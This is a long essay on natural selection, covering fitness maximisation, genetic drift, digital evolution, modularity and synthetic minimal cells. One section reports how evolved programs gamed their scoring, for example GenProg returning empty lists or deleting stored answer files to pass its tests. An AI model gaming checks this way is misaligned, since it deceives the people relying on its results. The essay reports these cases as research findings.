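If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the first term is the covariance of fitness with itself, which is its variance. A variance is never negative, so selection considered alone cannot lower average fitness. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" is a similar result for inherited differences in fitness. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (LaGatta, 2022) recounts that Price thought people had misunderstood the theorem because they took Fisher to mean the total change in fitness, when he meant only the part due to selection. A worse climate or better competitors can undo the gain from selection.

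Biologists who study behaviour often treat an individual animal as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as it could. The biologist Alan Grafen set out to prove that selection justifies this. In a 2002 paper that LaGatta quotes, he wanted to show that the connection between selection and optimisation is general, not "a coincidence in a special case".

Grafen connected the selection term of the Price equation to a formal description of an optimiser, which has a set of possible strategies and a quantity to maximise. In the simplest case, the quantity is the expected number of offspring relative to the rest of the population. He proved that if every individual uses the best available strategy, there are no differences in expected success for selection to act on, and no mutant with another strategy could spread. He also proved the converse, that if there are no such differences and no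 possible mutant could spread, every individual is using the best strategy.

In *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness* (2016), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argued that these results do not establish a biologically significant principle of maximisation. The results describe a population in which selection produces no further change, but they do not show that real populations reach that state.

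Sickle-cell disease shows how a population can settle short of the optimum. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with none, while people with two copies have a serious disease. If the relative fitnesses are 1 with one copy, 0.9 with none and 0.2 with two, selection brings the gene to a frequency of one in nine and holds it there. At that point, about 79 per cent of newborns have no protection and one in 81 has the disease. A mutation that gave protection without the disease would spread, so Grafen's conditions for optimality do not hold, but that mutation may never occur.

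Grafen acknowledged that the 2002 model still needed extending to cover cases in which the best strategy depends on what others do, or in which an animal helps its relatives reproduce. LaGatta adds that the model deals only with the selection term, not the full equation.

Birch suggests that biologists stop looking for a maximisation principle that theory alone can show to hold everywhere. They could instead look for principles that hold under stated conditions, and then show that a particular trait evolved under those conditions. Research on sex ratios already comes close to this. Hamilton stated how the insects must mate for his prediction to hold, and Werren chose a wasp that mates that way.

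### Is fitness what selection aims at?

Kaj Sotala makes a different objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He was answering an argument about AI that starts from the premise that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness. He thinks evolution didn't optimise any species for that.

Sotala imagines breeding peppered moths to make them paler. One gene has a pale variant and a dark one. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, and each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm. The pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45. The dark variant goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The pale variant's share rises from 0.6 to 0.675, as the Price equation requires. Sotala says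 it would be odd to describe this as optimising the moths for fitness. The breeder wanted pale moths, and the two fitness values measure how strongly the breeding favoured pale moths.

Sotala then replaces the breeder with birds that eat the moths they can see, and the equations stay the same. Dark moths spread in English cities blackened by soot, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. According to Sotala, selection was first for dark colour and then for pale, and calling both "fitness" hides the change. He describes the traits under selection as "in an important sense chosen at random".

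Selection also doesn't have to raise average fitness. Sotala takes an example from a textbook in which some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bush among bushes leaves 10 offspring and a tree among bushes leaves 12. Once trees are common, a bush leaves 3 and a tree 6, because trees shade one another and spend energy on wood. Trees leave more offspring than bushes at every stage, but the population's average falls from 10 to 6. In another of his cases, bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote spread first. Then bacteria with only the antidote do better, then bacteria with neither, and then the toxin makers again.

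Academic writers have made similar claims. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues that fitness, under each of four definitions, measures the intensity of selection, and that biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without the word. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, describes a long-running split between philosophers who define selection by differences in fitness and those who define it by a trait's causal role. Gardner calls fitness the "target of selection", but he means the quantity whose covariance with a trait drives change in that trait, so part of the disagreement is about words.

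The substantive disagreement is about prediction. One reader of Sotala's essay replied that the traits are "not drawn from a hat". Someone who knows that birds eat conspicuous moths can predict, before the soot arrives, that dark moths will spread. The same reader pointed out that cause and effect are reversed in the breeding example, where the breeder first picks a colour and then arranges for moths of that colour to reproduce, so only the breeder's taste explains the choice. In the wild, the criterion is always reproductive success, and the favoured colour depends on what helps moths reproduce in a given place.

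In the discussion of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, another reader considers animals that move from a cold region to a warm one. Selection favours long fur and then short fur, but the rule "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short" was an advantage throughout. In principle, extending the rule to every environment would amount to doing whatever maximises fitness. No animal carries such a rule, because it would be enormously complex, and a species that stays in the cold long enough loses its adaptations to heat. Selection favours any trait that gives the same results as the criterion in the selecting conditions, and simpler traits are easier to evolve, which is also why proxies are common.

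Sotala is right that fitness is not a trait selection can build, and that success at every step can leave everyone worse off. But "at random" is too strong, because reproductive success explains and often predicts which traits will spread. Selection makes inherited traits more common when they help their bearers reproduce more than their existing rivals in their current conditions. This description fits both the trees and the moths.

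Reproductive success also depends on the period measured. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay about chance in selection, describes imaginary tribes that can live in gardens or on a heath. In each generation, a garden tribe has a 99 per cent chance of multiplying tenfold and a 1 per cent chance of dying out, while a heath tribe always grows by 10 per cent. On average, the gardens are about nine times better per generation, and garden tribes will probably be far larger for dozens of generations. But a garden tribe has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000, so a tribe does better on the heath over a long enough period.

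### How small an advantage selection can detect

Chance matters in ordinary populations too. A moth with a better colour may still fly into a spider's web. Such accidents average out over thousands of moths, but a new mutation begins as a single copy, and one accident can remove it.

In 1962, the geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the probability that a mutation eventually spreads to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation. Take a population of *N* breeding adults with two copies of each gene, and suppose that each copy of the mutation raises fitness by a small fraction *s*. Let *u*(*p*) be the probability of fixation when the mutation makes up a share *p* of all copies. In one generation, selection changes *p* by about *sp*(1 − *p*), while chance scatters it around that value with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/(2*N*). The probability of fixation now must equal its average over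 the possible outcomes one generation later. To a close approximation this requires

*su*′ + *u*″/(4*N*) = 0

where the primes stand for the first and second derivatives of *u*. Since *u* must be 0 when the mutation is absent and 1 when it is universal, the solution is

*u*(*p*) = (1 − e^(−4*Nsp*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

A new mutation is one copy among 2*N*, so *p* is 1/(2*N*) and its probability of fixation is

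(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

A neutral mutation has no effect on fitness, so every copy of the gene has the same chance of reaching fixation, and the probability for a new mutation is 1/(2*N*). The table gives the results for a population of 10,000.

| Effect on fitness, *s* | Probability of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 396 times |
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 40 times |
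| 0.0001 | 0.020% | 4.1 times |
| 0.00001 | 0.0061% | 1.2 times |
| 0 | 0.0050% | 1 |
| −0.00001 | 0.0041% | 0.8 times |
| −0.0001 | 0.0004% | 0.07 times |

A mutation that raises fitness by one per cent is lost 98 times out of 100, whereas an engineer would rarely discard an improvement of that size. Such a mutation can still spread eventually because it may occur again. When the benefit is only 0.001 per cent, however, selection does barely better than chance, and an equally harmful mutation is two thirds as likely to become fixed as the helpful one.

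A common rule of thumb, also used in *Fruit of Preterition*, puts the limit at an *s* of about 1/*N*, which is 0.0001 here. *N* is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as it does in the real one. It is usually far smaller than the number of living individuals. Long-term estimates for humans are around 10,000, because our ancestors were few.

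The geneticist Michael Lynch generalised from this limit to the drift-barrier hypothesis, where "drift" means random change in gene frequencies. He applied it to the accuracy with which cells copy their DNA. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection favours more accurate copying. But as copying becomes more accurate, fewer errors remain to prevent, so each further improvement brings a smaller advantage. When the advantage falls to about 1/*N*, improvements stop accumulating, because slight deteriorations become fixed about as easily. Accuracy should therefore stop improving well short of what is physically possible, and it should be higher in species with larger effective populations.

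*The Divergence of Mutation Rates and Spectra across the Tree of Life* (2023), by Lynch and colleagues, reports that mutation rates per DNA site differ about a thousandfold between species, and that within each major group of organisms, species with larger effective populations have lower rates. The paper adds that the individual mechanisms for copying and repairing DNA can change freely as long as the whole system performs as well as before. Lynch's textbook *Evolutionary Cell Biology* (2024) extends the argument to other features of cells.

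The correlation needs some caution because researchers usually estimate effective population size by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate. Overestimating the mutation rate therefore makes them underestimate the population, which creates some of the expected pattern. More accurate copying may also take a cell more time and energy, and mutation rates could stop falling where this burden outweighs the benefit. The limit itself follows from the arithmetic of finite populations, so it does not depend on this evidence.

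Drift does not explain every imperfection. The fig wasps that Greeff and Newman studied produced too few sons in large clutches, which typically lowered their fitness by about one per cent. A one per cent improvement is a hundred times the limit that drift sets in a population of 10,000. Unless the wasps' effective population is very small, it is more likely that mothers lack a better cue or that no suitable mutation has occurred.

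### When people set the criterion

Selection can fail to serve people's purposes even when they choose the criterion themselves, as plant breeders and programmers can. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases of this from software that copies candidate solutions with random changes, scores them and breeds from those with the best scores.

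In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims was evolving virtual creatures made of jointed blocks to move across simulated ground. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over, and some turned somersaults to keep moving. Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began so that the fall no longer counted towards its score.

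Replacing a flawed measure does not always solve the problem at the first attempt. Another researcher, Peter Krcah, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It toppled over, swinging its foot into the air, and scored nearly ten times as well as the earlier jumpers.

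A third case comes from GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. Its criterion is the number of tests the changed software passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's solution always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched a set of stored answers, and one candidate deleted the files that held the answers. The scoring program then gave perfect marks to that candidate and to others.

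In each case, selection produced high scores on the criterion that people had written down. Someone who predicted the results from Sims's intention would have expected walking. The scoring rule and the simulated physics were better evidence, because falling is an easy way to be fast for ten seconds, although Sims did not foresee it. Lehman and colleagues chose the most surprising stories from 90 submissions, so we cannot tell from the collection how often this happens. But they think a gap between the intended and the actual criterion is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. In most of their cases, the researchers eventually corrected the measure and got what they wanted.

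### Choosing among candidates and steering towards a result

Engineers and programmers use "optimise" both for breeding virtual creatures and for guiding a missile. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that these are different kinds of process. In Demski's typical case of selection, a program constructs a candidate, gets a score for it and tries again, and only the final choice matters. A bad candidate wastes only the time spent testing it. His typical case of control is a heat-seeking missile. Each turn it makes changes which turns are possible later, and it cannot go back to try another route.

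It is also easier to assess how well a selection process has done than how well a missile has, because one can compare the process's final choice with a candidate picked at random. The missile takes only one path, so any comparison depends on a judgement about what else might have happened.

The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes selective processes from predictive ones. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because the resistant ones survive, whereas a hacker breaks into a secure system by working out what will succeed. According to the essay, a predictive optimiser can pursue its aim in new situations to the extent that its model of the world is correct. The products of selection tend to cope worse with unfamiliar conditions, and they need not intend the results they reliably produce.

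These two distinctions do not coincide. A thermostat steers the temperature of a room by correcting errors as they occur, and predicts nothing. Plankton that follow the light are similar, although selection among their ancestors produced the steering mechanism. A chess program has to play one game well, which is a control problem, but before each move it compares many possible continuations and selects one. For this reason, some readers of *Optimisation* suggest that prediction is often selection inside a model. Even so, the program never plays the bad moves it rejects, just as an engineer never builds the drafts that would collapse.

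Demski says he is still somewhat confused about where the boundary lies. He counts natural selection as selection, but it doesn't fit his typical case very well, because it never produces a final choice and every candidate is an organism living its own life. The trees and the toxic bacteria raise another difficulty, because in both cases earlier winners change which variant does best next.

People can also use prediction to set up a selective process, such as an art contest or an evolutionary program. Sims predicted that rewarding speed would produce walking, but the program produced creatures that fell over. He changed the conditions of the test, predicted again, and eventually got creatures that could move across the ground.

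## Does selection build systems with separable parts?

Engineers usually divide a machine into parts that they can understand and replace one at a time. If the pump in a washing machine fails, a mechanic can test and replace it, and the door and drum will work as before. A system is modular to the degree that its parts have many connections inside them and few between them. Someone who knows what a whole organism has to do can work out what each part is for, and what damage to it would cause, only if the parts have fairly separate jobs.

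Selection doesn't obviously favor systems whose parts do separate jobs. When Sims bred virtual creatures for speed, for example, whether anyone could understand a creature's body had no effect on whether it was selected.

### Tinkering and organic complexity

The biologist François Jacob gave the best-known argument that selected systems are tangled. In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), he compares natural selection to a tinkerer rather than an engineer. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the job, and a good one comes close to the best result the technology of the time allows. A tinkerer has no particular project and makes something workable out of whatever is lying around, such as string, wood or old cardboard.

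Jacob gives lungs as an example. Some fish that lived in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger surface absorbed more, so selection favoured pouches in the gullet, and these grew into lungs. An engineer would be unlikely to start a breathing organ from a food pipe, and people still choke because food and air share part of a passage.

Jacob thought the tinkering was clearest in molecules. He argued that new proteins come from altered copies of old genes, because amino acids joined at random would almost never form a working protein. After a gene duplicates, one copy can keep the old function while the other accumulates mutations and perhaps gains a new one. Biologists have since found some genes that arose from DNA that didn't code for protein, but copying remains a major source of new genes.

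Tinkering can link jobs that an engineer would have kept apart. Human blood has separate chains of reactions for clotting, for inflammation and for the "complement" system, which helps to kill microbes. Each chain involves about ten proteins that start out inactive. When something activates the first protein, it cuts the second at a particular point, a product of that cut then cuts the third, and so on. But a fragment from one chain can also act in another chain or in a quite different process. Jacob concluded that biologists generally cannot predict what such molecules will be and have to isolate them to find out.

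Jacob's most vivid example is weaker evidence than the blood proteins. He described the human brain as a new cortex laid over an older emotional brain and only partly in control of it, like a jet engine on a horse cart. This account came from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, and most neuroscientists now reject it because the brains of different vertebrates share the same main divisions.

Nesse calls the result of such a history "organic complexity". In *Natural Selection Is Simple, But The Systems It Shapes Are Unimaginably Complex* (2012), an essay for Edge, a website that asked scientists one question a year, he argues that the parts of organisms have indistinct boundaries and several functions each. Leptin, for example, usually thought of as a hormone that regulates fat, has many functions and can serve different ones at different times in the same cell. Serotonin affects mood, blood vessels,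 the gut and bone.

On his website, Nesse uses "tacit creationism" to mean the expectation that bodies have sharply bounded parts with specific functions. He thinks this expectation is common throughout biology and medicine, but he still considers an engineering view essential for understanding trade-offs between traits. In *RECOGNIZING THAT THE BODY IS NOT A MACHINE*, Nesse (2009) grants that the machine metaphor helped biologists discover how bodies work, but he suspects that some evolved systems are too complex for anyone to describe adequately.

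His evidence from genetics supports a weaker conclusion. In the 2012 essay he points out that genes account for about 80 per cent of the variation in human height, while the 180 genetic locations with the largest effects together explained only about 10 per cent. By 2022, Yengo and colleagues had studied 5.4 million people and found about 12,000 variants, which explain roughly 40 per cent of the variation among people of European ancestry. Geneticists can write down the list of variants, although it is very long. Many of the variants also affect apparently unrelated traits, which suggests that the parts are tangled. The number of variants is weaker evidence of this, since thousands of them might influence height through a few separate processes in growing bone.

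Jacob's examples also require some separability. A tinkerer can turn a broken chair into a radio cabinet only if the wood comes away from the rest of the chair, and a copied gene can gain a new function only if its protein works in a new setting. Jacob adds that vertebrates have at most about 200 types of cell and differ mainly in the number and location of each type. Tinkering therefore needs reusable pieces, even if it leaves them entangled.

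### Simon's watchmakers

Fifteen years before Jacob's article, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that evolution should favour systems with separable parts. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon 1962) begins the argument with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts and whose customers keep interrupting them by telephone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger unit, and finally joins ten of these units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

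Suppose each man has a probability *p* = 0.01 of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus then finishes about 43 of every million watches he starts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he finishes about 90 per cent of the assemblies he starts (0.99¹⁰).

Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. This is somewhat too high, because it counts only five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them run to the full ten. The average number of parts a watchmaker must handle to complete an assembly of *n* parts without interruption is

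[1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ − 1] / *p*

This gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora across all 111 assemblies. The ratio is therefore closer to 2,000, which is still large.

Simon makes a similar point with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations at random needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500. Evolution can likewise build something complex much faster if the intermediate stages are stable. Simon warns against taking the numbers seriously for biology, but concludes that systems made of parts within parts are the ones that have had time to evolve.

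His argument works best when the parts existed independently before they joined. Cells lived alone before any of them formed bodies, and mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its usable energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Most mutations, however, change an organism that is already complete, unlike a half-built watch, which can fall apart. Selection can keep adding links between existing parts as long as each new link helps. A body made of distinct cells can therefore still contain Jacob's tangled blood proteins.

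Simon called systems with weak but not negligible links between their parts "nearly decomposable". He imagined a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, but differences between rooms take much longer to even out.

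For example, take two rooms of two cubicles each. Suppose a one-degree difference between neighbouring cubicles changes the temperature of each by one degree per hour if they share a room, but by only a hundredth of a degree per hour if a thick wall separates them. Differences within a room then halve about every 21 minutes, and differences between rooms about every three days. For the first few hours, one can predict each room's behaviour while almost ignoring the other. After that, one needs only the average temperature of each room to predict what happens.

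A biologist who studies a nearly decomposable organ can treat the rest of the body as a few slowly changing averages. But Simon adds that people may find so many nearly decomposable systems partly because they cannot observe or understand the others.

### Thompson's circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes how the computer scientist Adrian Thompson used selection to build an electronic circuit whose parts are very hard to separate. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with many small cells that a user can connect in different ways by loading a string of bits. A program evolved 1,800-bit strings, each of which set up a block of 10 by 10 cells, and Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip rather than in a simulation.

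The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. According to slides by McDaniel that share the paper's title, each candidate received ten half-second tones, five of each pitch, in random order and without gaps. The fittest candidate had an expected number of offspring twice that of the middle one, and each new string had 2.7 mutations on average.

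The task is difficult because a cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. An engineer would normally supply a clock for timing the tones. Thompson supplied none, but after a few thousand generations he had a circuit that performed the task almost perfectly.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at a constant value and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed fewer than 40 of the 100. A few of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. An engineer relying on a wiring diagram would therefore have removed cells that the circuit needed.

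The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the same string into another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although another 100 generations of selection restored it. The circuit worked over a range of about 10°C, roughly the range of temperatures in the laboratory during the experiment. When he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows, the frequencies at which the circuit switched its output shifted, and outside that range it began to make mistakes.

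Engineers forbid most of these physical interactions because they make a circuit's behaviour hard to predict. Thompson's program measured what each candidate did instead of predicting it, so it could keep a useful interaction that nobody understood. The score did not penalise a circuit that would fail on another chip or on a hot day. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later scored candidates on several chips at different temperatures and obtained a circuit that worked over a much wider range. The first circuit was therefore fragile because the test conditions were narrow, not because selection inevitably produces fragile circuits.

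### When selection produces modules

Selection can also produce systems with clear modules, and researchers have tested what makes it do so. They usually represent a system as a network and measure its modularity as

*Q* = Σ [*l*/*L* − (*d*/2*L*)²]

*L* is the number of connections in the network. For each module, *l* is the number of connections inside it and *d* is the number of connection ends that belong to its members. The squared term is the share of the network's connections expected inside the module if the connection ends were joined at random. Suppose a network has two groups of four points, each point is connected to every other point in its group, and a single connection joins the groups. Then *L* is 13, each group has an *l* of 6 and a *d* of 13, and *Q* is about 0.42. The researchers use a program to search for the division into modules that gives the highest *Q*.

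In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated circuits with four inputs. One task required an output of 1 when both the first pair of inputs and the last pair had exactly one input on. Another required an output of 1 when at least one pair did. An engineer would give each pair its own comparator and add a few gates to combine the results. Switching between the tasks would then require changing only the combining gates.

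When Kashtan and Alon kept the task fixed, selection produced working circuits without separable parts. When they switched between tasks every 20 generations, the circuits developed separate comparators, and the population adapted within a few generations of each switch. They got similar results with simple neural networks.

Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, also report from this work that populations that started with modular circuits soon lost that modularity under a fixed task. Tasks that changed at random, with no sub-tasks in common, did not produce modules either. Change therefore favours separable parts when old parts remain useful in new combinations.

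*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), by Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson, showed that modules can also evolve when the task never changes. Their networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both sides contained certain patterns. When performance was the only criterion, the final networks typically had a *Q* of about 0.18. When the program also favoured networks with fewer connections, *Q* was typically about 0.42, and more than half of the runs produced networks with a separate module for each side. These networks also adapted faster when the researchers changed the task.

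The way a model penalises connections seems to affect whether modular networks evolve. Lorenz and colleagues describe a later mathematical model by Kashtan and colleagues in which stronger connections also reduced fitness, yet a constant task still produced non-modular networks. The penalty in that model depended on the square of each connection's strength, so one connection of strength 1 was penalised ten times as much as ten connections of strength 0.1. This encourages many weak connections. Clune and colleagues penalised the number of connections, so a network reduced its penalty most by removing connections altogether. This difference probably partly explains the different results. A nerve fibre takes up space even when it carries few signals, so the penalty for wiring in a brain may be closer to the one Clune and colleagues used.

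### Rebuilding organisms to a plan

If organisms had cleanly separable parts, biologists could redesign their genomes much as engineers redesign machines. In *Refactoring bacteriophage T7* (2005), Chan, Kosuri and Endy tried this with T7, a virus that infects the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some of its genes overlap, so the same stretch of DNA can code for the end of one protein and help start production of the next. Changing one gene can therefore damage another. The researchers separated such elements by copying the shared stretches and altering them so that each copy did one job. They replaced the first 11,515 of the virus's 39,937 DNA letters with 12,179 letters of their own arrangement.

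The virus that Endy's team rebuilt worked, so the overlaps in that part of the genome were not essential. It did not grow as well as the natural virus, but Springman and colleagues reported in *Evolutionary stability of a refactored phage genome* (2012) that it made up much of the difference when they selected it for fast growth.

In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), Hutchison and colleagues tried to simplify a cell by removing every gene it could do without. They started from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with a small genome. Their first design, based on existing knowledge of molecular biology and limited experiments on which genes mattered, did not produce a living cell. They had removed some genes that were not strictly essential but were needed for healthy growth. They also found pairs of genes that did the same essential job, so a cell could lose either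 one but not both. A test that disables one gene at a time would wrongly suggest that both are unnecessary.

After more experiments the team produced a living cell, called JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes. The researchers had kept only genes that the cell seemed to need, but nobody knew the functions of 149 of them, almost a third.

Researchers have since explained some of these genes. In *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, Breuer and colleagues (2019) worked out nearly all the chemical reactions by which a closely related version of the cell feeds itself and grows. Although the function of 30 essential genes remained unclear, a large part of the cell's chemistry did divide into understandable steps.

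JCVI-syn3.0 produced cells of very irregular shapes and sizes, but a related version with 19 of the removed genes restored divides more normally. *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell* (Pelletier et al., 2021) traced the improvement to seven genes that work together. Only two of these were known division genes. Four of the others coded for membrane proteins of unknown function, and nobody would have recognised these four as division genes from their sequences.

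The minimal cell also had less than half the fitness of the cell it was made from. Moger-Reischer and colleagues report in *Evolution of a minimal cell* (2023) that it regained the lost fitness within 2,000 generations of selection. As with T7, the designers' version worked, but selection could make it much fitter.

The most extensive recent changes are to the genetic code. Cells read the letters of a gene in groups of three, called codons. There are 64 codons but only 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons, and replacing a codon with a synonym doesn't change the protein. Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Escherichia coli with a 57-codon genetic code*, made more than 100,000 such replacements and removed seven codons from the bacterium's genome entirely. The bacterium survived but grew about four times more slowly than the starting strain. Synonymous codons can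 still affect how a gene's RNA copy folds or how quickly the cell reads it, and where genes overlap, a synonymous replacement in one gene can change the protein made from the other.

Grome and colleagues (2025) dealt with another kind of overlap in *Engineering a genomically recoded organism with one stop codon*. Three codons normally mark the end of a protein. The researchers wanted *E. coli* to use only one, so that the other two could code for new amino acids. Replacing the unwanted codons was not enough, because some of the cell's molecules still responded to them. The researchers altered a protein that ends protein production and an RNA molecule that normally delivers another amino acid, so that both responded less to one of the codons they wanted to reassign.

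These projects show that people can impose a good deal of order on an evolved genome. But the recoded bacteria still make essentially the same proteins, and the minimal cell contains a subset of natural genes. In both cases, the researchers modified an organism that already worked rather than designing one from scratch.

### The argument over engineering metaphors

Synthetic biology is the attempt to build new biological systems, often from standard parts. Boudry and Pigliucci (2013) argue in *The mismeasure of machine* that its engineering metaphors can mislead researchers about how living things work. They accept that optimality models are useful for whole organs and behaviour. Their main objection is that thinking of a genome as a blueprint makes the path from genes to traits seem more direct than it is. Many genes affect several traits, and the effect of one gene often depends on others.

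They also warn against assuming that an animal solves an engineering problem the way an engineer would. People can catch a ball without estimating where it will land, by keeping their eyes on it and adjusting their running speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. Baseball players are poor at predicting the landing place when they have to stand still. The brain may therefore have no part that calculates trajectories.

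Boudry and Pigliucci predicted that synthetic biologists would do better by borrowing genes whose effects they already knew, or by letting mutation and selection find solutions, than by designing organisms from scratch. For whole organisms, the prediction has been right so far. The minimal cell and the recoded bacteria are edited versions of natural ones, and their designers depended on repeated testing. The prediction has been less accurate for single proteins, which researchers can now design from scratch. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Designers can often predict how one protein will fold, but predicting what it will do among thousands of others is much harder.

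The microbiologist Víctor de Lorenzo defends the metaphor. In *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* (2018), he proposes the word "technonomy", modelled on "teleonomy", for the appearance of engineering without an engineer. He argues that knowing how a bacterium evolved may not explain how thousands of reactions can take place at once in such a small space. He finds it more useful to ask what a chemical engineer would need to run them, because that leads researchers to look for ways of keeping reactions apart and dealing with toxic waste.

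He also thinks Jacob exaggerated the difference between engineers and tinkerers. Engineers reuse old inventions too, as when a weak glue that had seemed a failure became the adhesive on Post-it notes. Evolution and design can also reach equally good solutions. In 2006, NASA flew antennas that an evolutionary program had designed, and they performed about as well as hand-designed ones.

The antennas support only part of his case. They performed as well as the hand-made designs, but they were oddly bent pieces of wire that few engineers would have drawn. A system that performs like a designed one may not be built like one, and synthetic biologists need to know how it is built if they want to change it.

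De Lorenzo's evidence about genes supports the same conclusion. Comparisons of bacterial genomes suggest that a living cell needs roughly 300 to 500 functions, yet a search for genes shared by all those genomes found none. One can therefore list these functions, but the list will not identify the parts that perform them in a particular species. He reports clearer modules in the very small genomes of bacteria that live inside other organisms. Some caution is needed even there, because the minimal cell shows that a small genome can still contain many genes that nobody understands.

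De Lorenzo largely agrees with the critics about the practical difficulties. A strong signal to copy a gene into RNA and a strong signal to make its protein should produce a lot of protein, but sometimes they produce little because the RNA folds back on itself. Efforts to cut down the *E. coli* genome had removed no more than 20 to 30 per cent of it. Cells can also lose designed functions as they mutate and reproduce. His remedy is to make parts "orthogonal", so that they do not affect one another, and he admits that the engineering metaphor cannot capture everything about a cell.

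In *Reconfiguring the Challenge of Biological Complexity as a Resource for Biodesign*, Szymanski and Henriksen (2022) question whether removing complexity is the right aim. A stripped-down cell may do one thing well under narrow conditions, while ordinary microbes can adjust to many conditions because their systems interact. Szymanski and Henriksen prefer methods such as directed evolution, in which researchers set a challenge and keep the cells that meet it. This produces a useful cell sooner, but the researchers may not understand why it works, just as Thompson did not fully understand his circuit.

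De Lorenzo disagrees with Boudry and Pigliucci less than it first appears. He recommends asking what a cell must do and which physical problems it has to solve, and engineering is a good guide to both. Boudry and Pigliucci object to the further assumption that each job has its own part, encoded by a simple set of genes. Researchers can use engineering to suggest what to look for and still test every part in the cell where it must work.

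### Where separable parts are likely

Bacteria often acquire genes from other bacteria, and this may favour modularity directly. Lorenz and colleagues describe a proposal by Paul Rainey and Tim Cooper, who imagined bacteria that could use a new food source if they picked up the right gene from another species. The gene would help most in a cell where it could work without disrupting other processes, so selection should favour genomes that accommodate foreign DNA easily.

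The travelling gene should also work better if it depends little on its host. T7, for example, carries a gene for its own RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. This enzyme responds to start signals in the virus's DNA but largely not to those in the bacterium's. De Lorenzo mentions it as a naturally orthogonal part, and synthetic biologists use it widely for that reason. The proteins of human clotting and inflammation, by contrast, have evolved together in the same bodies for hundreds of millions of years. No clotting protein has had to work without the others, so there has been little selection for removing the links between them.

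Modules may also arise because they limit damage. In one simulation that Lorenz and colleagues review, researchers selected networks for stability, and the networks became modular because disturbances spread less easily from one module to the rest. Some modules could appear without selection, when part of a network duplicates and the copies gradually diverge. But duplication does not explain why modules persist if a less modular system would work better. Also, most of the proteins that switch genes on and off in *E. coli* seem to have come from other bacteria rather than from duplication.

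Faster adaptation is a less dependable reason to expect modules. Modularity could reduce the harm mutations do by limiting each one to a few traits. In a model by John Welch and David Waxman, reported by Lorenz and colleagues, this kind of modularity helps when a single trait is badly suited to the environment, but may slow adaptation when all the traits are equally badly suited. The benefit therefore depends on whether the environment usually changes one demand at a time.

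Population size also matters, because useless connections are often only slightly harmful. The smaller the population, the more harmful a connection can be and still spread and persist by chance, through genetic drift. Clune's simulated networks became modular because the program counted every connection against them, but in a small population of animals, many unnecessary connections may do too little harm for selection to remove them.

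## Can an evolved organism have a single purpose?

Intertwined parts can still serve a single purpose, as in Thompson's circuit, where every cell that mattered helped to tell two tones apart. Organisms pose a further problem because selection can favour different parts of the same body for conflicting results.

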